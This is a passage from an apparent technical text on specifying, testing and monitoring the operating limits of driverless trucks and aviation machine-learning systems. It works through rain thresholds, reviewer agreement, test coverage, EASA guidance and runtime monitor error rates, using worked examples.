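"Heavy rain" has several published definitions. In Khastgir's optional classes, it runs from 7.6 to 50 mm an hour, with "violent rain" and "cloudburst" above that. AVSC counts all rain above 7.6 mm an hour as heavy. In an example from ASAM, heavy rain falls at more than 5 mm an hour and has drops more than 1 mm across. Rain of 6 mm an hour with drops that large is heavy only in ASAM's example. Rain of 60 mm an hour is "violent" rather than "heavy" in Khastgir's classes, so a program that used them and applied "not in heavy rain"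 literally would let a truck drive in it.

The manufacturer of the driverless trucks in the earlier examples could replace the phrase with a rule like the one below. The figures are invented, except for the rain rates of 2.5 and 7.6 mm an hour, which are where Khastgir's moderate and heavy classes begin.

- Stopping: the truck makes a safe stop if the rain rate at the truck, averaged over the last 60 seconds, exceeds 7.6 mm an hour, or if visibility averaged over the same period falls below 200 metres.
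- Speed: the truck may drive at up to 80 km/h while the same average rain rate is below 2.5 mm an hour, and at up to 60 km/h otherwise.
- Resuming: after a stop, the truck may set off again once the average rain rate has stayed below 5 mm an hour, and visibility above 300 metres, for ten minutes.
- Missing data: if the truck has had no valid reading of rain or visibility for 60 seconds, it is outside its limits.
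- Owner: the manufacturer's head of safety owns the rule. Operators may make it stricter but not looser.

"Visibility" here means the meteorological optical range, the distance over which the air weakens a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5% of its original strength. PAS 1883 recommends measuring it in metres.

The thresholds should come from tests of the truck. Meteorologists chose 7.6 mm an hour without considering truck cameras, and if the truck begins to miss obstacles at 6 mm an hour, the limit has to be lower. Weather classes are still a useful starting point because forecasters and operators already know them.

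The averaging time can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose that steady rain of 2 mm an hour turns into a one-minute burst of 30 mm an hour. The 60-second average passes 7.6 mm an hour after 12 seconds, by which time the truck has travelled at least 200 metres. A ten-minute average would peak at 4.8 mm an hour, and the truck would drive through the whole burst without formally leaving its limits. But with a very short window, a few seconds of hard rain or one faulty reading could stop the truck.

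ISO mentions another way to include time, by permitting up to two minutes of heavy rain. The truck would not have to stop for brief showers, but at 60 km/h it could travel 2 km in rain of any intensity above the threshold. The rule would also have to specify whether a ten-second pause in the rain restarts the two minutes.

The separate threshold for resuming keeps the truck from repeatedly stopping and starting. Suppose successive one-minute averages are 7.4, 7.8, 7.5, 7.9 and 7.3 mm an hour. With a single threshold of 7.6, the truck would cross its limit four times. With the rule above, it stops once and waits for the rain to ease. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis, and many thermostats use it.

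It makes the limit less clear, because the current weather alone does not determine what the truck may do. At 6 mm an hour, the truck may continue if it is already driving but may not set off if it has stopped for rain. To label the logs correctly, a reviewer needs to know whether the truck has stopped for rain and how long the rain rate has since been below 5 mm an hour, so the developer should record both.

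### What the rain rule leaves out

Every choice in the rule excludes something that could matter:

| Choice | What it leaves out | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Rain rate | Spray from other lorries after the rain has stopped | A longer following distance on wet roads |
| Visibility distance | Glare from low sun on a wet road | Limits on the sun's height and direction |
| Measurements of the air only | Standing water, which reduces grip | A maximum water depth in millimetres |
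| A 60-second average | A ten-second burst of 40 mm an hour on a dry day, which averages only 6.7 | A second threshold over a shorter time |
| Measurement at the truck | A downpour 2 km ahead | Weather radar, or reports from other trucks |

PAS 1883 has entries for standing water and for the sun's height and position, and it mentions glare, but it has no separate entry for spray. Khastgir points out that the effect of rain may depend on the size of the drops, so two showers with the same rain rate can affect sensors differently. Visibility describes what people can see, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. A truck that relies on radar or laser scanners may stop detecting an obstacle at a shorter or longer distance than the visibility figure suggests. Khastgir also advises developers to consider combined conditions, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze.

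Alternatively, the limit could apply to the effect instead of the cause, by requiring the truck's sensors to detect a reference object at 150 metres whatever the weather. Spray, glare and a dirty lens would count if they reduced the detection distance below that. But a dispatcher could not tell from a weather forecast whether the truck would be able to run, and the truck would be using its own sensors to judge whether they were working. Using both kinds of limit seems better than using either alone, because the weather thresholds allow planning and can be checked against independent records, while the detection distance covers some of the causes that nobody listed. How to measure these quantities on the road depends on the choice of sensors and detectors.

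Some omissions can be left as they are, because each addition needs its own measurement and evidence. Hawkins's advice to add detail only about conditions found to affect the vehicle applies here too.

### A test of whether the wording is clear

A developer can find out how clear a limit is by asking two reviewers to apply it separately to the same records. Suppose that they label 1,000 logged minutes as inside or outside "not in heavy rain". Each reviewer labels 100 minutes as outside, but only 60 of these are the same minutes:

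| | Reviewer B: inside | Reviewer B: outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: inside | 860 | 40 |
| Reviewer A: outside | 40 | 60 |

The reviewers agree on 920 of the 1,000 minutes, or 92%, but most of those are minutes of fine weather that nobody would dispute. Of the 140 minutes that at least one reviewer called outside, they agree on only 60, or 43%. If each reviewer had called the same number of minutes outside but they had never picked the same minute, their overall agreement would still have been 80%.

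Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. If each reviewer had labelled 10% of the minutes as outside at random, both would have chosen "outside" for 1% of minutes (0.1 × 0.1) and "inside" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9). The expected agreement is therefore 82%. Kappa is the improvement on chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

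κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers achieved only a little over half of the possible improvement over chance. Raw agreement overstates their consistency even more when exits are rare. If each reviewer had marked 10 minutes as outside the limit, and they had agreed on 6 of those minutes, raw agreement would be 99.2%, but kappa would be only about 0.60.

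Disagreement of this size matters for the safety claim. Both reviewers would report an outside share of 10%, so their summaries would not show the disagreement. The share is 6% if a minute counts as outside only when both reviewers label it that way, and 14% if either reviewer's label is enough. At the invented rates used earlier, of 1 harmful event per million hours inside the limits and 100 outside, the total harm rate would be about 6.9 per million hours in the first case and 14.9 in the second.

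The 80 disputed minutes are more useful than the kappa figure, because they show what to rewrite. If most of them fall at the beginning and end of showers, the limit probably needs an averaging time. If most involve spray, the limit needs a rule on whether spray counts. After rewriting the limit, the developer should repeat the test on new minutes, since wording adjusted to settle 80 known disputes may not settle others. The minutes should also come from many days, because a thousand consecutive minutes last less than 17 hours and might include only one storm.

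With a numerical rule and complete recordings, kappa should be close to 1, because the reviewers are only comparing numbers with thresholds. Any remaining disagreement points to a gap in the rule or the data. But a high kappa does not show that the limit is set correctly. Two reviewers could agree perfectly on whether rainfall exceeded 50 mm an hour, even if that threshold lets the truck drive when its cameras can detect very little.

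### When nobody can list all the conditions

Engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the task. Nobody can write a complete set of rules for recognising a pedestrian, so engineers train a model on examples instead. It may then seem unreasonable to expect them to list every condition that affects the model. They may not know that it performs badly when long shadows fall across wet cobbles, and they can't set a threshold for a condition they haven't thought of.

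The main objection to this procedure is that a written limit cannot anticipate every condition. ISO accepts that no practical operational design domain (ODD) covers everything a vehicle may meet, so it calls for clear boundaries and a fallback. Experts also cannot easily foresee how conditions interact. Christensen and colleagues consider some interactions, such as those that depend on the weather, almost impossible to define in advance.

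But the objection does not justify vagueness about known conditions, and a limit doesn't have to describe every scene within it. A rainfall limit of "below 7.6 mm an hour" is clear without describing what a pedestrian looks like in the rain. A written limit is still incomplete, because it does not address the risk from conditions and interactions that nobody has identified.

In an earlier interview study, practitioners struggled even with familiar conditions such as weather. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people with experience of machine learning for critical uses, mainly in cars and telecommunications, and identified 17 challenges. Three interviewees said that an unclear design domain made it hard to specify training data. One recalled a decision to collect data in "varying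 weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should come from darkness, rain or snow. Five interviewees said that the safety standards used in their companies gave no suitable guidance on developing machine-learning models.

Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems were, and the study predates the release of OpenODD. One of its themes is still relevant, though. A team may set the limits of the design domain to fit the data it happens to have, when it should set the limits first and use them to decide which data to collect.

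Christensen and colleagues turn this dependence into an explicit method. It derives the ODD from records of operation, in six steps:

1. Collect records of the operating conditions and label each one as inside or, where known, outside the ODD. Set aside some of the inside records for later.
2. Merge records that are identical within the resolution of the recording equipment, so that a condition does not gain weight merely because it occurred often.
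3. Centre a smooth bump on each remaining inside record. Its height is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 further away. Bumps are wider where records lie close together and narrower where they are isolated.
4. Combine the bumps into a single score between 0 and 1 for any set of conditions.
5. If a record from outside the ODD scores above a chosen maximum, shrink the bump that contributes most to its score, and repeat until every outside record is below the maximum.
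6. Use the records set aside in the first step to choose a threshold. Conditions that score at or above it are inside the ODD.

The formula for the combined score α at a point x is:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Here αᵢ(x) is the height of bump i at x, and N is the number of bumps. If two bumps have heights of 0.5 and 0.4 at a point and the others are negligible there, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Several nearby records can therefore put a point inside the ODD even if no single record is close enough to do so.

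Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using about 622,000 recorded states for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres and 386,000 for the part that handles horizontal ones. They already knew the correct ODD, so they could check the derived one against it with a million test points for each part. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD, compared with 79% and 74% if it had accepted every point. However, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the known ODD for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the records did not cover large parts of that ODD.

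Such a limit is cautious, but an aircraft system held strictly to it would be unavailable in about half of the conditions it was meant to work in. The researchers had chosen a threshold intended to exclude no more than 10% of valid records. That guarantee applies only to new records that resemble the old ones, and many of the test points came from elsewhere in the known ODD.

In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues treated one region of the vertical system's data as forbidden and compared their method with a convex hull, the shape formed by wrapping tightly around the other records. The hull wrongly included 55% of test points from the forbidden region. Their method included 4.2% without using any examples from the region, and about 0.6% after using some. Its results were less stable with sparse data. In an artificial test with five conditions and a threshold fixed in advance, the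 overlap between the derived and correct ODDs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.03 with the standard setting for the width of the bumps but reached 0.59 with another.

The method has a serious gap as an answer to the objection. It finds the shape of the boundary, including interactions that an expert might miss, but someone must first choose which conditions to record. It also assumes correct labels and future conditions that resemble past ones, and Christensen and colleagues did not test what happens when either assumption fails. Most importantly, they acknowledge that the method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If a fleet has often driven through dangerous fog and the records carry no "outside" label, the derived ODD will include that fog. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the derived ODD as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case and as a support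 for expert judgement.

A derived limit is also hard for people to use. No driver or dispatcher can read a boundary made of 622,000 bumps, and ISO requires an ODD that its users can understand. Software can apply the boundary, and it will always give the same answer for the same conditions, so the reviewers in the earlier test would have nothing to dispute. But the method seems most useful for checking a written limit. For the trucks, it might show that the records contain no driving at dusk in more than 5 mm of rain an hour, a combination that the written rule permits. The manufacturer could then test the trucks in those conditions or forbid them. The method would not show that spray matters unless the records included spray.

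## Showing that the tests cover the stated limits

A manufacturer can set a precise rain limit and still have little evidence that its vehicles are safe within it. Suppose its driverless trucks are allowed to drive in up to 7.6 mm of rain an hour, but nearly all of its training images and test runs come from dry days. It would be clear whether a truck was within the limit, but the tests wouldn't show how it would behave in 6 mm of rain an hour.

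Such gaps matter more for machine learning than for ordinary software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers mainly from aerospace, rail and car companies, explains that a classical algorithm follows instructions, whereas a machine-learning component's behaviour depends on data. An engineer can read an instruction about wet roads even if nobody has tested it, but a trained model contains no such instruction. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) adds that developers commonly use the training data and their coverage as a partial substitute for a formal specification. If the data leave out rain at night, the model may not learn to handle it, and tests drawn from the same data will not reveal the problem.

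### Counting the combinations

Suppose the trucks' limits cover eight conditions, such as rain, light and road type, and engineers divide each into four values. For rain, these could be none, below 2.5, 2.5 to 5, and 5 to 7.6 mm an hour. That gives 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. If each took an hour to test, one truck driving nonstop would need about seven and a half years to try them all.

Pairwise coverage takes far fewer tests than testing every combination. It requires every value of each condition to occur at least once with every value of every other condition. Eight conditions with four values each form 28 pairs of conditions, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 448 pairs of values. Each test covers 28 of them, so covering them all takes at least 448 / 28 = 16 tests.

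Sixteen tests are too few to cover every pair of values among eight conditions with four values each. Any two conditions have 16 pairs of values, so each pair would have to appear in exactly one test. Each rain value would then appear in four tests, so any given test would share its rain value with three others. It would also share its light level with three others, and these would have to be different tests, because two tests with the same rain and the same light would repeat a pair. Eight conditions would therefore require 24 other tests, and there are only 15. Thirty-two tests are enough, because 16 can cover every pair among five conditions and engineers can use that design twice. Each time, they sort the eight conditions into five groups and vary the conditions in each group together, choosing the groups so that no two conditions share a group both times.

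These 32 tests include only about 0.05% of the combinations. Pairwise coverage gives little evidence about problems that arise only when three conditions occur together, such as a wet road, low sun and worn lane markings. The 32 tests can cover at most 1,792 of the 3,584 possible triples of values, so at least half remain untested.

Testing a pair of values once also proves little, because a truck that mishandles the pair one time in ten will pass nine times out of ten. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1% for one pair takes about 300 independent tests without a failure, and doing this for every pair would take at least 4,800 tests.

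### Weighting by exposure and severity

After covering the pairs, a developer has to decide where more tests would be most useful. The expected harm from a set of conditions is its share of driving (exposure), multiplied by the failure rate there and by the average harm per failure (severity). If the truck passes all n tests in those conditions, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The sum of the resulting bounds on harm is smallest when the number of tests in each set of conditions is proportional to the square root of exposure × severity.

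With 10,000 tests and invented figures for exposure and severity, the rule gives:

| Conditions | Share of driving | Relative harm per failure | Tests in proportion to driving | Tests by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 1 | 9,000 | 5,600 |
| Rain by day | 9% | 2 | 900 | 2,500 |
| Rain at night | 1% | 10 | 100 | 1,900 |

Rain at night makes up 1% of the driving but gets 19% of the tests. With this allocation, the sum of the bounds is less than a quarter of what it would be if tests were allocated in proportion to driving. Dividing the tests equally would require no estimates of exposure or severity and would give a sum about 24% above the minimum, so it is a reasonable choice when those estimates are poor. The developer should keep a minimum number of tests for every set of conditions, because the rule assigns none to conditions wrongly assumed never to occur.

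### Limits on the system and limits on its learned component

Weather, speed and place are limits on a whole vehicle or aircraft. A learned component inside it receives only images or numbers, so its limits concern properties such as image brightness, an object's size in pixels or the range of a measurement. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing work uses the term operational design domain (ODD) for both kinds of limit, and notes that their boundaries do not always align.

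In this example, which uses invented figures, a camera system finds the runway as an aircraft comes in to land. The system is allowed to operate in clear daylight within 3 km of the runway, and its developers trained the model on runways at least 12 pixels wide. With this camera, an object's width in pixels is 1,000 times its real width divided by its distance. At 3 km, a runway 45 metres wide is therefore 15 pixels wide, but one 30 metres wide is only 10. Between 3 km and 2.5 km from the narrower runway, the system is within all its operating limits even though the runway is below the model's 12-pixel minimum.

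The developer could reduce the system limit to 2.5 km, exclude runways narrower than 36 metres, or train and test the model on smaller images. Brightness is harder because it has no such simple formula. It depends on the sun, wet tarmac, the camera settings and dirt on the lens, so the developer has to measure it in recordings from across the system's permitted conditions.

Conversely, an image can be ordinary while the aircraft is flying faster than its limit allows. An input can also satisfy both sets of limits and still be unlike anything in the training data, for example if the runway has unfamiliar markings. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) therefore starts from categories of data and uses them to work out how the component could affect the aircraft system around it.

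### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives detailed guidance on this step in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). The guidance covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with people under their oversight (Level 2). These levels are unrelated to the driving levels with the same numbers. EASA uses "ODD" for the component's limits and "operational domain" for the whole system's limits. In driving, "operational domain" usually means the conditions a vehicle actually meets.

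For a machine-learning component, the guidance asks for the following work:

1. Experts in the aircraft system and in the component review the ODD's parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another. They also review conditions defined in words, such as weather.
2. The developer collects data to match the ODD and divides them into training, validation and test sets. In safety-related uses, the test set must share no data point with the other two.
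3. The developer checks that the data are complete. One method is to divide the ODD into multidimensional boxes, one for each combination of value ranges, and count the data points in each box.
4. The developer checks that the data are representative, for example by comparing the distribution of altitude or time of day with the expected one.
5. The developer measures the model's performance on the test set and checks its stability throughout the ODD, including rare and extreme cases.

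Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If fog makes up 0.1% of flying, a representative set of 10,000 test images contains about ten in fog, too few to measure performance in fog well. A set with equal numbers from every condition has plenty of fog images, but its overall error rate does not reflect the rate in normal service. EASA asks for data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)", which does not resolve the conflict because a uniform sample usually differs from one that matches service. It is sensible to test every condition adequately and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs, as Herd and colleagues do.

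EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how far the model's errors in service could exceed those in development. It accepts that, for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. The bounds also describe average errors, so a model could perform poorly in fog even if its bound is tight.

The guidance does not fix the size of the boxes or the number of points each needs. It calls for several methods, chosen case by case, and extensive expert judgement. This flexibility is probably unavoidable, but it makes a coverage percentage almost meaningless unless the choice of boxes is justified. If the truck engineers divided each of their eight conditions into two values instead of four, they would have 256 combinations instead of 65,536, and the same data would appear to cover far more of the ODD.

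Translating the system's limits into the component's limits is another weak point. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on it. AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, makes this translation a separate step. According to Mohseni and colleagues, the York researchers added two stages to a cycle of data management, training, verification and deployment. In these stages, the developer sets the scope of the safety argument and derives the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system. The operating limits therefore shape the requirements before anyone collects data, and data management and verification later provide the evidence of coverage.

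Issue 02 may soon be replaced. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that it had published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which a person may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

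### A coverage check on a collision-avoidance system

EASA expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", but nobody had a standard way to demonstrate it. In an earlier study by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, engineers compared mission types with operating environments and judged the result by eye. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, in which every relevant box must contain at least one data point from a scenario that somebody has run.

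They tried it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Number of bands |
|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | 32 |
| Seconds until the aircraft are closest | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 |

Multiplying these gives 55,296,000 boxes. Stefani and colleagues treated the previous advice as a single band and assumed that the other aircraft flies level, which cut the number of boxes by a factor of 288 (9 × 32), to 192,000.

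They then removed boxes that they considered impossible or harmless. With t seconds left, the aircraft can come dangerously close only if their difference in altitude, in feet, is at most:

h = 100 + (3,200 / 60) × t

Here 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near collision, and 3,200 feet a minute is the fastest rate at which the aircraft can close the gap by its own climb or descent. With 10 seconds left, h is about 633 feet, so the researchers excluded larger differences. They also excluded encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. These rules left 76,416 boxes.

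The researchers' 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work fell into only 2,001 of the relevant boxes, or 2.62%. The rows also fell into 4,454 boxes that the rules had removed as irrelevant, which made up more than two-thirds of all the boxes with data. Low coverage was to be expected because nobody had designed the earlier scenarios to cover the ODD, but the result shows that a large dataset can cover very little of it. The method also lists the 74,415 empty relevant boxes, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

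The altitude rule follows from how fast the aircraft can move, but excluding aircraft that are moving apart is harder to justify. The system's own advice can change their direction, and a wrong instruction could make a safe encounter dangerous. Because the other aircraft is assumed to fly level, even filling all 76,416 boxes would show nothing about one that is climbing or descending, although the stated ODD includes vertical speeds of up to 3,200 feet a minute for both aircraft.

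Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a full box shows only that somebody tested those conditions, and that the model may still have given the wrong advice. They also acknowledge that treating all boxes equally can direct effort towards improbable encounters. A developer could leave out very unlikely boxes, but only if the certification authority agrees.

### Gathering more evidence or narrowing the limit

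When coverage is thin, the developer can collect more evidence or exclude the conditions that lack it from the stated limits. Suppose there are no records of the trucks driving at dusk in more than 5 mm of rain an hour, and these conditions make up 0.5% of their planned hours. Supporting a bound of 100 harmful events per million hours in these conditions would take 30,000 hours without an event. Collecting those hours through ordinary driving would take 6 million hours in total, or nearly seven years of nonstop driving by 100 trucks.

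The developer could save time by sending trucks to rainier places, spraying water on a test track or generating synthetic images. EASA allows synthetic data to fill gaps, but says that test data should ideally be real. A developer who uses synthetic rain therefore also has to show that it affects the model as real rain does. If the new tests reveal errors and the developer retrains the model to correct them, the old test set may no longer be independent, and the developer may have to collect another.

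Narrowing the limit is quicker. EASA lists limitations among the possible responses when errors cluster in one region of the ODD, and they also make sense where there is no evidence. The trucks would lose at least 0.5% of their hours, and probably more, because a dispatcher would also cancel trips that might run into rain at dusk. The trucks would also have to recognise the excluded conditions and stop. If they missed a tenth of them, 0.05% of their driving would be outside the limit. At the invented rate of 100 harmful events per million hours outside the limit, this would add only 0.05 events per million hours to the total rate, but missing all of them would add 0.5. Narrowing the limit therefore requires evidence that the trucks can detect the excluded conditions, rather than evidence about how they drive in them.

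For the trucks, it seems better to start with a narrower limit, which the manufacturer could widen as evidence accumulates. Narrowing the limit works less well when the gaps are many and scattered. No pilot could follow a limit with 74,415 exclusions, and a simpler limit that avoided them all might leave almost no conditions in which the system could be used. Narrowing also works only for conditions that the operator can avoid or leave safely. An airline can avoid fog by keeping an aircraft on the ground, but a pilot cannot control how fast another aircraft climbs towards it. For those encounters, the developer has to gather the evidence or provide another safeguard that works without the model.

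## Detecting that a limit has been crossed

A driverless truck can stay out of heavy rain only if something detects the rain. This is the job of a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether a limit still holds. The moment when operation passes outside the limits is called a limit exit. A monitor can miss a limit exit or report one that hasn't happened. A correct alarm is also of little use if it comes too late to act on.

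### What different monitors observe

Position and speed are the easiest conditions to monitor because the vehicle can measure both directly. Satellite positioning and a map identify the road, wheel sensors give the speed, and a simple rule compares each value with its limit. Dario and colleagues note that such rules can be verified and certified. But a rule can give the wrong result if its inputs are wrong. If roadworks have put two-way traffic on one side of a motorway since the last map update, the truck may have the wrong road type even when its position is exact. To validate the measurements, engineers compare them with those from a more accurate instrument and leave a margin for the error they find. If the position can be wrong by 10 metres, the truck should treat the edge of its permitted area as 10 metres closer. A vehicle can also measure a condition without enforcing the limit, as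 the use of Tesla's Autopilot on unsuitable roads shows.

When a vehicle cannot measure a condition, its developer may choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, a truck without a rain gauge might estimate rainfall from a weather feed or from its wiper speed. The feed covers an area several kilometres wide and is some minutes old, so it can miss a short downpour on one stretch of road. The wipers respond to the water currently on the windscreen, but they also run in spray from other trucks, and a fast setting may not distinguish 6 mm of rain an hour from 12. To validate either proxy, the developer could fit rain gauges to a few trucks and compare their readings with the proxy minute by minute. The comparison should cover each season and region of use, because a feed that works well in steady winter rain may do badly in summer thunderstorms.

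Sensor health checks look for problems in the sensor itself. They can test whether a camera delivers its images on time, whether part of the picture is black, white or frozen, and whether the camera and radar detect the same objects. They can catch causes that nobody listed, such as mud on the lens. They can miss thin, even fog, because a clean, working camera still delivers a normal-looking picture, only without the distant cars. Comparing sensors helps most when they work differently, since the same glare can blind two cameras side by side. Engineers can validate these checks by causing the problem deliberately, such as by covering a lens or driving through dust. They should record whether the alarm comes and how long it takes.

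An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the model's training data. An image may differ from that data in form, such as its brightness, or in content, such as a type of vehicle that the training images did not include. Simple statistics can reveal differences in form, but finding differences in content requires software that can interpret the scene. In both cases the detector measures only how unfamiliar an input is, and a model may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on one that closely resembles its training data. Developers measure the false alarm rate on ordinary images kept out of training. They measure the detection rate on images that they have altered or collected from elsewhere, so it covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input that they thought to include.

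The remaining monitors look inside the model or at its outputs. Some compare its internal values with those recorded during correct predictions. Others use its confidence score, estimate its uncertainty by comparing several models, or check that its answers are consistent over time. A consistency check can raise an alarm if a car disappears from the model's output between one image and the next, but it can't catch a car the model never detected, because the output looks the same as it would for an empty road. To validate these monitors, developers need data with known correct answers so they can tell when the model was wrong.

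### Three monitors on a landing system

Dario and colleagues sort this work into three categories. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks the stated operating conditions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An "out-of-model-scope" (OMS) monitor checks the model's internal values or outputs for signs of a mistake. Many methods labelled OOD detectors belong in the third category, because an odd internal value can come from an unusual input or from the model's error on an ordinary one.

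The researchers tested one monitor of each kind on a system that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft comes in to land. Its stated limits require:

- a position and angle within a defined approach region, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway
- a single runway with distinctive markings, fully visible in the image
- clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other bad weather

Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic images available for training lay within the approach region. The researchers discarded the rest and trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, keeping images of five other runways for validation. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there.

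The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and angle with the approach region. The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image, namely brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the picture is) and the amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training set. The OMS monitor compared the detector's internal values for each runway it found with the ranges recorded during correct detections. The table gives the results as percentages of all test images:

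| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD only | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD only | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| OMS only | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught errors in 9.7% of the images, nearly half of all the errors, and Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But they did so by rejecting 40.8% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught errors in 8.2% of all images. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The OMS monitor alone lowered it to 18.1% while rejecting about a tenth of the images.

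The ODD monitor is meant to reject images from outside the approach region, whether or not the detector gets them right. It rejected 20.5% of the images. The detector was wrong on 22% of the rejected images and 20% of the images inside the region, so leaving the region hardly affected accuracy in this test. The limit may be narrower than the detector needs.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered the test images with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels of severity. These results are again percentages of the images in each altered set:

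| Alteration | Detector errors | Caught by OOD monitor | Caught by OMS monitor | Correct results rejected by OOD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 31.1 |
| Dense fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 8.0 | 66.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 13.4 |
| Severe noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 4.7 | 18.4 |

The OMS monitor did poorly on severe noise. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the model they supervise, so whatever disturbs the model can disturb the monitor too. The monitor probably also has little to examine when the detector finds no runway.

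The fog results are more revealing because the system's stated limits exclude fog. The ODD monitor could not detect fog, since the dataset recorded position and angle but not weather, so the OOD monitor was in effect a proxy for the missing weather measurement. Every foggy image was outside the limits, so the OOD monitor should have rejected them all, even those on which the detector was correct. It rejected 95% in dense fog but only 40% in light fog, compared with 19% of the unaltered images. An aircraft takes many images during an approach, which would give the monitor repeated chances to detect light fog, but also just as many to raise a false alarm in clear weather.

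These monitors were deliberately simple and were tested on synthetic images, and more sophisticated ones may do much better. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if limit exits are rare. Suppose that the trucks would spend 1% of their operating time outside their limits. A monitor catches 95% of that time, and also raises an alarm during 5% of the time inside the limits. In 10,000 minutes, or about a week of nonstop driving, the result is:

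| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the limits | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the limits | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The monitor works well as a safeguard, cutting undetected time outside the limits from 1% of operation to 0.05%. At the invented rate of 100 harmful events per million hours outside the limits, the resulting harm falls from 1 event per million hours of operation to 0.05 if the trucks stop at every alarm. But only 95 of the 590 minutes of alarm are real, or about 16%, so an operator would see about five false stops for every justified one.

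The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the trucks leave their limits. In a region where they were outside their limits 10% of the time, 68% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of inside and outside images, 95% would be. Reporting only the 95% figure would mislead an operator in a dry region, where a smaller share of alarms would be real, so it is better to report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

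False alarms are easier to notice than missed exits, which puts pressure on designers to loosen the monitor. Suppose they raise its threshold so that false alarms fall to 0.5% of the time inside the limits, while detection falls to 70%. The trucks now have about 120 minutes of alarm a week instead of 590, and nearly 60% of those minutes are real. Drivers and dispatchers will see the difference in the first week and probably regard it as a great improvement. But undetected time outside the limits rises from 5 minutes a week to 30. At the invented rates, this would cause one extra harmful event in 4 million hours, or about one every four and a half years for a fleet of 100 trucks driving nonstop. The designers may have moved to other jobs before that harm appears.

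People stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong, so a monitor that relies on a human driver can become less safe as it becomes more sensitive. Making the truck slow down for a doubtful alarm and stop only for a clear one would reduce the consequences of mistakes. Designers could also require two monitors to agree. If both had the error rates above and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would detect about 90% of the time spent outside the limit, and 78% of their alarms would be real. Their mistakes are unlikely to be unrelated if they use the same camera.

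The detection rate is difficult to measure. The 5 missed minutes do not appear in the alarm log, so the developer needs an independent record, such as a rain gauge, to find them. Even with that record, detecting 95 of 100 minutes is compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 98%. The range would be wider if all 100 minutes came from two or three storms.

### How far ahead a monitor has to look

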